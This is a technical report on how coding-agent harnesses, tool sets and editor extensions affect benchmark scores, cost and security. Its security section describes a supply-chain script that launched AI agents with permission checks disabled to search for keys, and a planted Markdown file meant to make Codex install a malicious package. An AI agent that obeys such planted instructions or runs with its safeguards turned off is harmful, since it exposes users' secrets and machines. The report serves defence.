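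The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which Fusion joined in November according to GitHub (2026), must be read with similar care. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) cites a set of Terminal-Bench scores that used Terminus-2 for most models but Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Liu and Han report two scores for the same model in different harnesses on a public terminal benchmark, 52.1% and 57.8%. The 5.7-point gap is hard to interpret because ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points.

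Workplace data have the same problem. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, than in weeks when they used neither. The comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, and engineers chose which tool to use and when. Several also moved to Copilot CLI after a workshop, so training and enthusiasm may account for part of the difference.

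### Harness effects compared with model effects

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 18 models in the same harness, Copilot CLI, on SWE-bench Verified. Scores ranged from 64.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, a spread of 25.4 points.

Some studies varied both the model and the harness. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, a broader benchmark that did the same:

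| Study | Only the harness changes | Only the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, share of outcomes that change | 13%, the same as a rerun | 26% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 4.9-point spread over five harnesses | 16.8-point spread over twelve models |
| Arjmandi | 1.25 points for each of two models | 34.7-point spread over four models |
| *RealCLI* | Spread of 4 to 19 points, depending on the model | Spread of 16 to 30 points, depending on the harness |

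These spreads somewhat overstate how much more the model matters than the harness. Scores for twelve models will usually spread further than scores for five harnesses, and one weak model can widen the range. Without DeepSeek V3.2, the spread across Arjmandi's models falls from 34.7 points to 9.5.

On well-specified tasks, switching between good harnesses that suit the model usually changes the score by 0 to 5 points, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between two runs of the same agent. Switching from a weak model to a strong one raises the score by 15 to 30 points. An outdated or mismatched harness can lower the score by 10 points or more, as it did in Visual Studio and in several of the cross-maker pairings. Many changes of model have an effect of about that size.

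The top five models in Copilot CLI scored within 5 points of each other, so for someone who already uses one of them, switching to another may matter no more than switching between Copilot CLI and Claude Code. With these models, the harness may affect the bill more than it affects the number of tasks completed.

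## How the choice of tools changes the result

GitHub's harness benchmark let each agent use its own built-in tools, but other experiments have varied the tools directly. With current models and well-specified tasks, replacing one small set of basic tools with another hardly changes how many tasks an agent completes, though it can change the cost by a quarter. A long list of tools is riskier because it takes up context and makes it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

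### The editor's tools and the terminal's

Copilot in VS Code had about 40 built-in tools in late 2025, before any extension or tool server added more. They included tools for Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its output), for web pages and for running tests. Terminal agents do the same basic jobs with fewer. The VS Code names below come from Kasper, and Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, give those for Claude Code and Codex:

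| Job | Copilot in VS Code (Local harness) | Claude Code | Codex CLI | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | `read_file` | `Read` | `exec_command` | `bash` |
| Search the project | `semantic_search` and others | `Grep`, `Glob` | `exec_command` | `bash` |
| Edit files | `replace_string_in_file` or `apply_patch` | `Edit`, `Write` | `apply_patch` | `bash` |
| Run commands | `run_in_terminal` | `Bash` | `exec_command` | `bash` |

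A specialised tool can replace several shell commands. Suppose a shop's code calculates discounts in a function called `adjustTotal`. An agent that searches the text for "discount" misses the function and may try several more words, while `semantic_search` matches by meaning and might find it in one call. A language server, which analyses code for an editor, can list every call to `adjustTotal` or report a type error without running the code. A debugger can pause the program and show the price before and after a discount is applied. But each added tool is also one more option that the model could choose by mistake.

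### What five tool servers cost

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives approximate sizes for the tool definitions of five common servers:

| Server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 743 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,909 |
| Sentry (error reports) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
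| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 948 |

If the shop's developer connects all five, the definitions take up 55,000 tokens, or 27.5% of a 200,000-token window, before the agent reads the request. Slack's 11 tools need almost as much room as GitHub's 35, so the number of tools doesn't reliably predict how many tokens they use. The definitions from these servers are also relatively long. Anthropic's *Tool search* puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 each.

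With the five servers, a long task also needs compaction sooner. The earlier example session, which filled the window at about round 96, would start at 65,000 tokens instead of 10,000 and fill it at about round 68. Caching can cut the price of the repeated definitions by up to 90%, but they still take up space in the window.

Models can also confuse similar tools. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when names are as close as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* says Claude chooses less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model that received every tool's definition picked the right tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. That test scored single choices, but a coding agent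 can often recover from a wrong call by reading the error and trying again, so its completion rate should fall less than its accuracy in choosing tools.

### Copilot's shorter tool list

*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* (2025) describes how GitHub cut Copilot's default list in VS Code from 40 tools to 13, which cover project structure, reading and editing files, searching, and the terminal. GitHub put the other built-in tools into four groups, for notebooks, web interaction, the VS Code workspace and testing. The model receives each group as a single "virtual tool", and calling it adds the group's tools to the prompt.

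When the model opens the wrong group of tools, it wastes a round and breaks the cache. For example, when a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into the `dev` branch, the model often opened the search, documentation and local Git groups before it reached the merge tool. GitHub added a step that compares the request with every tool's description and loads the best matches in advance. The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts they represent have similar meanings. In benchmarks, the tool the model needed was already loaded 94.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% with a fixed list.

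GitHub tested Copilot with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks that included SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Copilot's success rate was 2 to 5 percentage points lower with all 40 tools loaded than with a shorter list. In live use, the shorter list reduced the average wait by 190 milliseconds for the first token and 400 milliseconds for the complete response. Someone chatting with Copilot might notice the difference, but saving 400 milliseconds on every round of a 100-round migration would shorten it by only 40 seconds.

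GitHub doesn't give the number of runs or the uncertainty, and a 2-point gain could easily be noise. Its description of the failures is perhaps more useful. With the full tool list, the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary tool calls. In the editor sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, users also complained most often about broken constraints. A long tool list might be one reason, though nobody has tested this.

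The instructions that come with a tool also affect the result, so comparing two sets of tools also means comparing the quality of their instructions. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how engineers replaced the review agent's own search tools with Copilot CLI's `grep`, `glob` and `view`. Reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems, because the instructions encouraged the agent to browse the whole project. The engineers kept the new tools but rewrote the instructions to have the agent start from the changed lines and open only the code it needed. The average review then cost about 20% less than with the old tools, at the same quality. Similar instructions brought no such gain in Copilot CLI, where tasks are broader.

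### Loading definitions only when needed

Tool search goes further than grouping. In Anthropic's version, a request to open a pull request might go like this:

1. The harness sends the provider every definition but marks most of them as deferred. The model receives only the search tool and a few common tools.
2. The model searches for "pull request".
3. The provider finds up to five matching tools by default and adds their full definitions at the end of the conversation.
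4. The model calls one of them. It can use the same tools later without searching again.

Tool search leaves the start of the prompt unchanged, so caching still works. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, it cuts the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It also improved accuracy on Anthropic's tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, the stronger model, gained less, and later models may too.

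Savings in ordinary use are smaller. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports experiments with VS Code users in which the median user's total tokens per session fell by 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Claude models. Tool definitions are only part of what a session sends, and the median user probably has far fewer than 58 extra tools. The bill presumably fell by less than the token count, since most of the definitions would have been cached and charged at a lower price.

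Tool search adds a step, so Anthropic recommends loading every tool if there are fewer than ten. The search also depends on good tool descriptions. If it finds no matches, it returns an empty list rather than an error, so an agent working overnight could carry on without a tool that was available. Copilot originally used Anthropic's search for Claude models but now runs its own, which matches by meaning. Caldwell and U report that this change reduced the rate of user errors with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4%.

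### How much specialised tools save

The measured benefits of semantic search are small. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports 2% less time per task and no change in quality. According to AI Engineer (2026), Cursor found that semantic search raised code retention by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. These averages include many requests that didn't need semantic search, so the gain on a search like the one for `adjustTotal` could be much larger.

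Language servers have more mixed results. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared one with `grep`, the standard text search. To find the file that needed changing, Claude Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with the language server and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, saved tokens (26%). When listing every call to a function, Opus gave no false matches with the language server, while about a quarter of its answers with `grep` were wrong. Both methods missed about a third of the real calls.

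When renaming a function across several files, `grep` succeeded on all six renames, compared with 67% for a language server that returned only locations and 83% for one that also returned the surrounding lines. Both versions of the language server missed a mention of the old name in a comment, because a language server doesn't count comments as references. If the shop's developer renames `adjustTotal`, a text search finds such a comment. The percentages are rough, since they come from only six renames in one small Python project, but the reason for the failure is clear. Xu didn't test diagnostics such as type errors, which may be the more valuable feature during a migration.

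A debugger seems to add little to a shell. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, gave two open-weight models either a shell or a Python debugger, along with the same tools for searching, editing and testing. Across three runs of SWE-bench Verified, both models solved 56.7% of tasks with the shell. With the debugger, one solved 49.6% and the other 40.3%. Chance explained most of the cases where a model solved a task with the debugger but not with the shell, and two shell runs together solved more tasks than one run with each tool. Giving the models both tools didn't improve on the shell alone. The models may have done better with the shell because they had more training with it.

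Stronger models barely need a debugger on short programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026), Daxerer, Glock and colleagues planted 610 one-line bugs in short Python programs, then disguised the code by rewriting it. Three current models found 96.7% to 99.9% of the bugs in the disguised programs just by reading the code. Telling them to run and debug it before answering raised the two lower scores by 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points but used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the models opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They usually ran the program instead, which any agent with a shell can do.

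### The case for the shell alone

In a 2024 test by its developers, the research agent SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher on SWE-bench with purpose-built tools for searching and editing than with a plain shell. The same project later released mini-SWE-agent, a shell-only agent with about 100 lines of code. By September 2026, it had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 5, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the testing company Vals AI. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

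Two models on that leaderboard also have results in their makers' harnesses:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6%, $1.92 per task | 85.8%, $0.67 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6%, $1.36 per task | 76.4%, $0.65 (Codex) |

The shell-only agent solved more tasks in both cases, but it cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long. The large time gap suggests that other settings, such as reasoning effort, also differed, so the lead is weak evidence that fewer tools are better. Liu and Han found almost no difference in their more careful comparison. The benchmark is also a problem. Kasper notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that models could sometimes reproduce the published fixes from memory.

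It is still strong evidence that a capable model can fix ordinary bugs in Python projects without dedicated tools for reading, searching or editing.

### Three tool surfaces on two kinds of task

The best direct test of the tool surface is the July 2026 experiment by Yang and colleagues. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, keeping the model, harness and prompts the same while changing the tools. Each agent worked with three surfaces:

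- The normal surface had all the agent's default tools.
- The shell-only surface kept the shell and read-only browsing tools but removed the file-editing tools.
- The code-only surface replaced everything with a single MCP tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code and keeps its variables between calls.

The agents attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model, and 100 SWE-bench tasks that required changes to an existing project. They tried each task three times with each surface and had an hour per attempt. To prevent cheating, the researchers deleted the project's Git history before the agent started and added the grading tests only after it had finished.

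The paper compares code-only with whichever other surface was cheaper, which was shell-only for computation and normal for project changes. It gives differences in success rates, not the rates themselves, but its figures on how often the surfaces agreed imply the ranges in the second column. They count a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts passed:

| Task and agent | Tasks solved with any one surface | Success, code-only minus rival | Cost, code-only against rival |
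|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 92–93 of 93 | 0.0 points (p = 0.74) | −24.6% (p < 0.001) |
| Computation, Codex | 89–92 of 93 | +2.5 points (p = 0.10) | −6.7% (p = 0.25) |
| Project changes, Claude Code | 49–58 of 100 | −1.7 points (p = 0.47) | +14.4% (p = 0.12) |
| Project changes, Codex | 42–51 of 100 | +0.3 points (p = 0.70) | −19.9% (p < 0.001) |

(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the surfaces were really equal.)

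None of the differences in success rate is statistically significant. The agents solved nearly all the computation tasks, which left little room for a difference. The project changes are a better test, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. For Claude Code, the 95% interval estimated from the p-value runs from roughly 6 points worse with code-only to 3 points better.

The code-only setup was clearly cheaper for Claude Code on computation and for Codex on project changes. The normal tools were cheapest for Claude Code on project changes, though that could be chance. The shell-only setup was never the cheapest. It was second cheapest on computation, and for Codex on project changes it was the most expensive, costing 4.8% more than the normal tools (p = 0.005).

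Codex saved money by combining operations. It made about 18 calls to the model per task with either set of tools, but it averaged 17.1 tool calls with the code-only set, compared with 22.9 with its normal tools. Its scripts also trimmed their output, so the 99th-percentile length of a tool result fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. In the shop's migration, one script could read three files and print only the lines that mention the old payment library.

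When Claude Code had to write a Python script for each edit instead of calling `Edit`, it produced 40% more output tokens on project changes. The increase was greatest on tasks with more editing. But on the 49 tasks that it solved with every set of tools, using only scripts cost 4.1% more, so most of the extra cost came from long attempts at tasks that it often failed. A developer should probably leave Claude Code's editing tools on for a difficult migration and could turn them off for a data-processing job.

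Codex has no switch for removing its patch tool, so the researchers told the model not to use it. The Codex results therefore depend on the model following that instruction. In the 110 logs they checked, the researchers found 11 uses of the tool with the two restricted surfaces, compared with 344 with the normal one. They also adjusted the costs for caching, which they couldn't turn off, but both significant savings remained without the adjustment.

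Even the normal tool set in this experiment was a terminal agent's short list, with no added tool servers. The results therefore don't contradict GitHub's finding that performance was worse with 40 tools than with 13, and they don't show how either agent would perform with the 58 extra tools in the token example.

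## Tools and tool servers that arrive with editor extensions

Researchers chose each agent's tools in the experiments on tool surfaces, but on a developer's own machine, many tools arrive with extensions or project files. An extension installed last year to browse a database may also give Copilot a tool for querying it, and a file in a colleague's project may start a tool server. Terminal agents pick up tools in similar ways, through project files, plugins and user settings. These tools are often useful, but the ones nobody chose for the task can be loaded without the developer noticing.

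### From an extension's manifest to the model

VS Code's *Language Model Tool API* includes a sample extension with a tool that counts open editor tabs. If the online shop's developer installed it, the tool would reach the model like this:

1. VS Code asks whether the developer trusts the extension's publisher, unless they have already installed something from that publisher. The question is about the publisher, not the tools.
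2. VS Code reads the extension's manifest, a file called `package.json`, which declares the tool's name, descriptions and inputs.
3. The extension starts and calls `vscode.lm.registerTool`, which links the declared name to the code that counts tabs.
4. The developer asks Copilot to fix the discount bug. Copilot works out which tools are available and sends their definitions to the model with the request.
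5. If the model calls the tool, VS Code checks the inputs against the schema, runs the extension's code and returns a sentence such as "There are 4 tabs open."

In step 4, the model receives something like this, although the exact format depends on the provider:

```json
{
  "name": "chat-tools-sample_tabCount",
  "description": "The number of active tabs in a tab group in VS Code.",
  "parameters": {
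    "properties": {
      "tabGroup": {
        "description": "The index of the tab group to check. [...]",
        "default": 0,
        "type": "number"
      }
    },
    "type": "object"
  }
}
```

The developer asked about a discount, and the model now also knows how to count tabs. It will probably ignore the tool.

The manifest has separate description fields for the model and the user. The user sees "Count the number of active tabs in a tab group." The two descriptions agree here, but an extension's developer could give the user a short summary and the model a page of instructions.

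Even this sample has a small mistake. According to the part of the description omitted above, the tool checks the active tab group if the model leaves out the number, but the schema also sets a default of 0. If the model sends 0, the code counts the tabs in the first group, which may not be the active one, and reports on the "0th tab group".

An extension can also set conditions on when a tool is available. With the condition `debugState == 'running'`, the tab counter would be available only while the developer was debugging, so two requests a minute apart could include different tools.

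A tool registered by one extension is visible to every other extension, but the model receives it only if the request includes it, according to the API reference published by vshaxe, a project that supports the Haxe language in VS Code. Copilot has included registered tools by default. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes VS Code adding the definitions of all available tools to the prompt, though grouping and tool search now delay adding some of them.

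According to the API guide, every extension tool shows a confirmation dialog, which the user can turn off permanently by choosing "Always Allow". In the Copilot harness, whether a dialog appears also depends on the session's permission level and saved approvals.

### When the extension brings a server

An extension can register a tool server instead. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* explains that the extension declares a provider in its manifest and supplies code that returns a list of servers. Each entry contains either a web address or a command that starts a program on the user's machine. The editor calls this code automatically by default, according to JetBrains' *registerMcpServerDefinitionProvider*, a Kotlin version of the API reference.

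VS Code can start tool servers when the user sends a chat message. Each server then lists its tools, and VS Code stores the list for later sessions, according to GitHub. A setting controls this automatic start, but VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* says the setting doesn't stop a Copilot session from starting servers that the session manages itself.

A server is harder to review than a registered tool. The tab counter's manifest contains the text that the model will read, but the manifest in JetBrains' example of a server provider contains only an identifier and a label, "Cool Cloud Registry", because the tool descriptions don't exist until the server responds. Searching the configuration files may not help either. Cursor's *Extension API reference* describes functions that let an extension register servers and plugin folders without editing those files.

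The rules on trust depend on where a server comes from. According to VS Code's documentation, a trust prompt appears before a server first starts and again when its configuration changes, unless the user starts the server directly from its configuration file. Servers defined in a project's own files now inherit the user's decision to trust the project, and Microsoft warns that they can therefore start without a separate prompt.

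Most of an extension's access does not depend on its tools. Extensions run with the same permissions as VS Code itself, according to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, so they can read and write files, use the network and start other programs. Switching off an extension's tools stops the model from calling them but leaves the rest of the extension running.

### Checking what the model received

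VS Code's *Use tools with agents* describes a Tools tab for Copilot sessions that lists the available tools and lets the user turn off optional ones. The choice applies to any session with the same harness on the same host, across windows and user profiles. If the shop's developer turns off the database tools for one test, they may also be missing from an unrelated project the next day. In the Local harness, a button in the chat box opens a similar list.

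The Chat Debug view shows which instructions and tool definitions reached the model, according to VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*. A separate panel records the events in a session, but only if the developer turns on logging first. If logging was off during an overnight migration, the developer can't recover the event log afterward to investigate an odd result. Copilot Chat's log folder can also contain files with the complete system prompt and the tools, according to a copy of VS Code's troubleshooting instructions in SkillsMP's *Troubleshoot*. When the exact wording matters, these files are more useful than the editor's list of tools.

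### The terminal's equivalents

A terminal agent has no editor extensions, but it can acquire tools from several other places. The table compares them with the editor's:

| Source | Who adds the tools | Which agents receive them | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code extension | The extension's developer, once a user installs it | Agents in windows where the extension runs | In every project, while the extension is on |
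| `.vscode/mcp.json` | Anyone who can change the project's files | Agents in VS Code, with some exceptions | In that project |
| `.mcp.json` in the project folder | Anyone who can change the project's files | Copilot in VS Code and the terminal, and Claude Code | In that project |
| `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | The user | Copilot in VS Code and the terminal | In every project on that machine |
| Agent plugin | The plugin's publisher, once a user installs it | Agents that support the plugin | Until the user removes it |
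| `--additional-mcp-config` | The user or a script | Copilot CLI | For one session |

The two project files affect the most people because everyone who downloads the project gets them. If the shop's developer adds a server to one of them, the whole team's agents might have its tools by the next day.

Both kinds of agent can use plugins. GitHub (2026) added them to VS Code in its February release, and users install them from the same view as extensions. Even if a plugin adds no new tool, its skills can include instructions for the model to run commands in the shell it already has.

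The `--additional-mcp-config` option applies to a single session. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, it adds a server to those in the user's own file and replaces any installed server with the same name. A script that uses it to add one server to a nightly job could therefore leave the user's other servers connected.

Some servers can also add context after the work has started. Anthropic describes MCP servers that push Telegram messages or other outside events into a Claude Code session while the user is away. This could help during a long migration, for example by reporting a failed build, but it also lets someone other than the user add text to the model's context.

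Server settings have also passed between editors and terminals. In August 2025, VS Code imported them from Claude, Cursor and Windsurf by default, which *Visual Studio Code and autodiscovery of MCP servers* (2025) criticized. VS Code now imports by default only the settings from Copilot CLI. GitHub (2026) later made servers configured in VS Code available in Copilot CLI and Claude sessions within the editor.

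Trusting a project can also be enough to start its servers in a terminal. Copilot CLI loads a project's servers only after the user trusts the folder, according to Awesome Copilot's *Understanding MCP Servers*. The security company Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started such servers as soon as the user accepted the folder prompt, without asking about each server or showing what would run. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because it regards the folder prompt as the security boundary. VS Code handles project servers in much the same way, so neither the editor nor the terminal is clearly safer for opening an unfamiliar project.

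### What the shared Copilot harness changes

Copilot's editor and terminal versions now share a core, but they don't automatically share tools. Suppose the shop's developer has the tab counter and three servers. The database server asks for a password when it starts, a browser server tests the checkout page, and another connects to the company's issue tracker:

| Tool source | Copilot harness in VS Code | Copilot CLI in an ordinary terminal | Cloud session |
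|---|---|---|---|
| Tab counter, from an extension | While its window is connected | No | No |
| Database server, in `.vscode/mcp.json` | No | No | No |
| Browser server, in `.mcp.json` | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Issue tracker, in `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | Yes | Yes | No |

The session loses the tab counter when its window closes, as it would any tool that a window supplies. The database server is also unavailable, even though it works in the Local harness. VS Code forwards servers from `.vscode/mcp.json` to Copilot sessions, except those that need to ask the user for input. Typing the password into a Local session first doesn't help, because VS Code rejects the server before looking up the stored value. The developer would have to supply the password another way, such as through an environment variable, or sign in through the browser if the server supports it.

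The browser server is less certain to work in a cloud session. The harness reads `.mcp.json` on whichever machine it runs on, so the project must include the file and the cloud environment needs the right software and credentials. According to GitHub, the older cloud agent on GitHub Actions gets its servers and their secrets from the repository's settings. A GitHub-managed connector, still in preview, avoids some of this setup because it is linked to the user's account and available across Copilot's products.

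A developer who copies a server's entry from `.vscode/mcp.json` to the newer, portable `.mcp.json` to make it work everywhere may also lose the server's sandbox. The sandbox settings in `.vscode/mcp.json` let a user restrict which files and websites a server can reach, and the `.mcp.json` format has no such option.

Saved prompts have a similar problem. Cornelißen reports that the Copilot harness no longer loads VS Code's prompt files. A migration tool turns them into skills but drops their lists of permitted tools. If the shop's team had a code-review prompt that was limited to reading files, the resulting skill might no longer have that limit.

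Two custom agents with the same name and instructions may also have different tools, depending on the `target` field in each agent's file. When VS Code added the field, the value `vscode` allowed any tool installed in the editor, while `github-copilot` was for agents in the cloud or on the command line and allowed a narrower set, according to VS Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025).

### Three attacks through trusted software

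On 29 October 2026, someone placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it was available for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it affected no more than 5,000 users. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the tampering affected versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS, and that an Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were not affected.

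The extension collected information about the machine and its user, then tried to set up lasting remote access. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) quotes Cursor's exception for "highly unusual circumstances" in which the editor had started with administrator rights. This suggests that the remote access failed on most machines, but the data collection didn't depend on remote access. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reported the removal by the next day, and Cursor published instructions for checking and cleaning affected machines.

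In *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026) calls this a supply chain attack, which reaches people through software they already trust. Ordinary malware caused the harm described, so the attack didn't require the model to read a bad tool description or make a mistake. People who used Claude Code only in a terminal, downloaded from Anthropic, were not exposed.

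Attackers also exploited terminal agents in August 2025, when they published tampered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. Installing one ran a script that looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The script disabled permission checks when it started any agents it found, and prompted them to list files that might contain wallets or keys. The attackers' code then posted stolen data in public repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts.

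The tampered versions were available for several hours before npm, the package registry, removed them. GitHub disabled the repositories, and Nx changed how it publishes releases. The attackers could use the agents as a ready-made way to search a machine with plain-language instructions. Some editor users were also at risk, because the Nx extension for VS Code could fetch the newest version of Nx automatically.

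A third attack used only text. In research published on 22 October 2026, Forever Security described a Markdown file in a Downloads folder with instructions written to make Codex install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports the attempt but gives no count of victims. Codex's usual sandbox might have blocked the download, but not for a developer running with Full Access.

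These cases don't show whether editors or terminals are safer overall. An extension's code can do harm as soon as it runs, even if the user never opens the chat. A terminal agent has a shell and a model that follows instructions, both of which an attacker can use, and Copilot in VS Code has much the same.

### Counts of counterfeit extensions and exposed secrets

*Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX, an extension registry that several VS Code-based editors use. All of them contacted the same domain, and 19 collected identity details from Git and automated build systems. Those details could help someone reach private code. The count doesn't show how many developers installed the extensions.

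Cursor, Windsurf and other editors were recommending extensions that didn't exist on Open VSX, so anyone could claim the unused names. To test how easily a fake could spread, the security company Koi published a harmless placeholder under the name of a PostgreSQL extension. It drew more than 500 installs, according to Aviatrix. The installs show that developers act on an editor's recommendations, but not how often they do. The editors' makers and Open VSX later fixed the problem.

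Configuration files that add tool servers can also leak secrets. The *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* report counted 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files during 2025, according to NHIMG, a site about the security of machine accounts. Some may be old or no longer usable. The project file that gives the shop's team a database server could also expose the database password to anyone who can read the repository.

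None of these figures estimates how often a malicious tool description reaches a coding agent, or how often the agent acts on it.

### Defences and their limits

Microsoft scans each new version of an extension in its marketplace for malware, runs it on an isolated machine and signs it. If Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, VS Code uninstalls it automatically. These checks don't cover Cursor's separate marketplace, and uninstalling an extension can't recover data that has already left the machine. Checking the publisher's name would probably not have helped in the October case either, since the package was called `Anthropic.claude-code`.

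VS Code now also waits two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version, which gives others time to notice a bad release, according to GitHub (2026). If Cursor had used the same delay and the tampered version had appeared at the start of the 11-hour window, Cursor could still have installed it automatically for about nine hours. A longer delay would catch more attacks but also hold back urgent security fixes.

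Opening an unfamiliar project in Restricted Mode is a better defence against bad project files, because it disables agents there until the user has reviewed the contents. But VS Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that a malicious extension can ignore the restriction.

Companies can limit which servers their developers use. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP) support in VS Code is generally available* (2025), GitHub's policy for MCP servers was off by default for organisations. Later that year, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) described two options for administrators. "Allow all", the default, only recommends the company's registered servers, while "Registry only" blocks unregistered ones. At the time, Visual Studio could display the registered servers but didn't enforce the restriction.

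An allow-list of servers also doesn't cover tools that an extension registers directly, such as the tab counter. A company needs a separate list of permitted extensions to control those. A server approved by name can still change its tools after approval.

Asking for approval again when a server changes has the same weakness. VS Code asks again when the configuration changes, but a remote server can change its tools while keeping the same address. A local server can also change under the same configuration. The example in VS Code's configuration reference starts a browser server with `@playwright/mcp@latest`, which requests the newest version, so a developer could approve that line once and run different code a week later. Specifying an exact version would help for a local server, while a remote one would need a check on the tool definitions.

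VS Code may also save a different server configuration from the one the user approved. NHIMG describes a flaw in VS Code's server installation dialog and advises companies to check the stored configuration instead of relying on the preview.

A sandbox limits the damage a bad server can do once it is running. VS Code can sandbox local servers on macOS and Linux, but not on Windows, and it automatically approves tool calls from sandboxed servers. That is reasonable if the restrictions are tight. But the sandbox won't stop the shop's database server from deleting orders if the server is allowed to reach the database and has a password that permits deletion. Giving the server a read-only password would prevent this, whichever harness makes the call.

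## Existing tests of editor work and of long tasks

The tools an agent receives in VS Code depend on extensions, open windows and project files, so a realistic test of that agent has to run VS Code. Few benchmarks do, and one that does, Microsoft's VSC-Bench, is internal to the company. IDE-Bench gives models editor-style tools without an editor. LongCLI-Bench and RealCLI set longer tasks in a terminal and also test what happens when someone helps or interrupts the agent.

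### Why SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are weak evidence

The two best-known benchmarks give the agent one prompt and no user, so they can't measure what supervision in an editor contributes. Models have also memorised some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. A model that remembers the fix hardly needs to search the project or run its tests, so two harnesses could tie on SWE-bench Verified even if one is much better on unfamiliar code.

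OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Kasper finds many of Terminal-Bench's tasks closer to isolated terminal puzzles than to the work people bring to an editor. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 0.69 source files and 228 lines of code per task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks take an expert about 207 minutes on average, but they give the agent very little existing code to understand or break.

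High scores on Terminal-Bench may not carry over to new tasks either. The AI data company Mercor built a held-out extension of version 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.5% on the original and 47.5% on the extension, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.4% and 45.8%. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the old ones.

### VSC-Bench: the real editor, inside Microsoft

Each VSC-Bench task starts in a container, where the test program launches VS Code, opens a project and sends the agent one or more prompts. The tasks cover features that public benchmarks mostly don't test, such as custom agents, extensions, tool servers, browser use and multi-turn conversations. Microsoft measures whether the agent solved the task, how much effort and how many tokens it used, and how long it took.

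According to Kasper, VSC-Bench also evaluates whether the agent used the editor, terminal, language services, browser and tools in a way that fits VS Code. That is sensible for a team deciding what to ship, but it could penalize a terminal agent that produced the same code with `sed`. VSC-Bench would need different scoring to compare the two kinds of agent fairly.

Microsoft hasn't published the tasks' lengths or a table of scores. Kasper's chart summarises 40 runs across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. The highest effort setting used more tokens than the one below it but solved slightly fewer tasks. With about five runs per combination, the drop could be due to chance.

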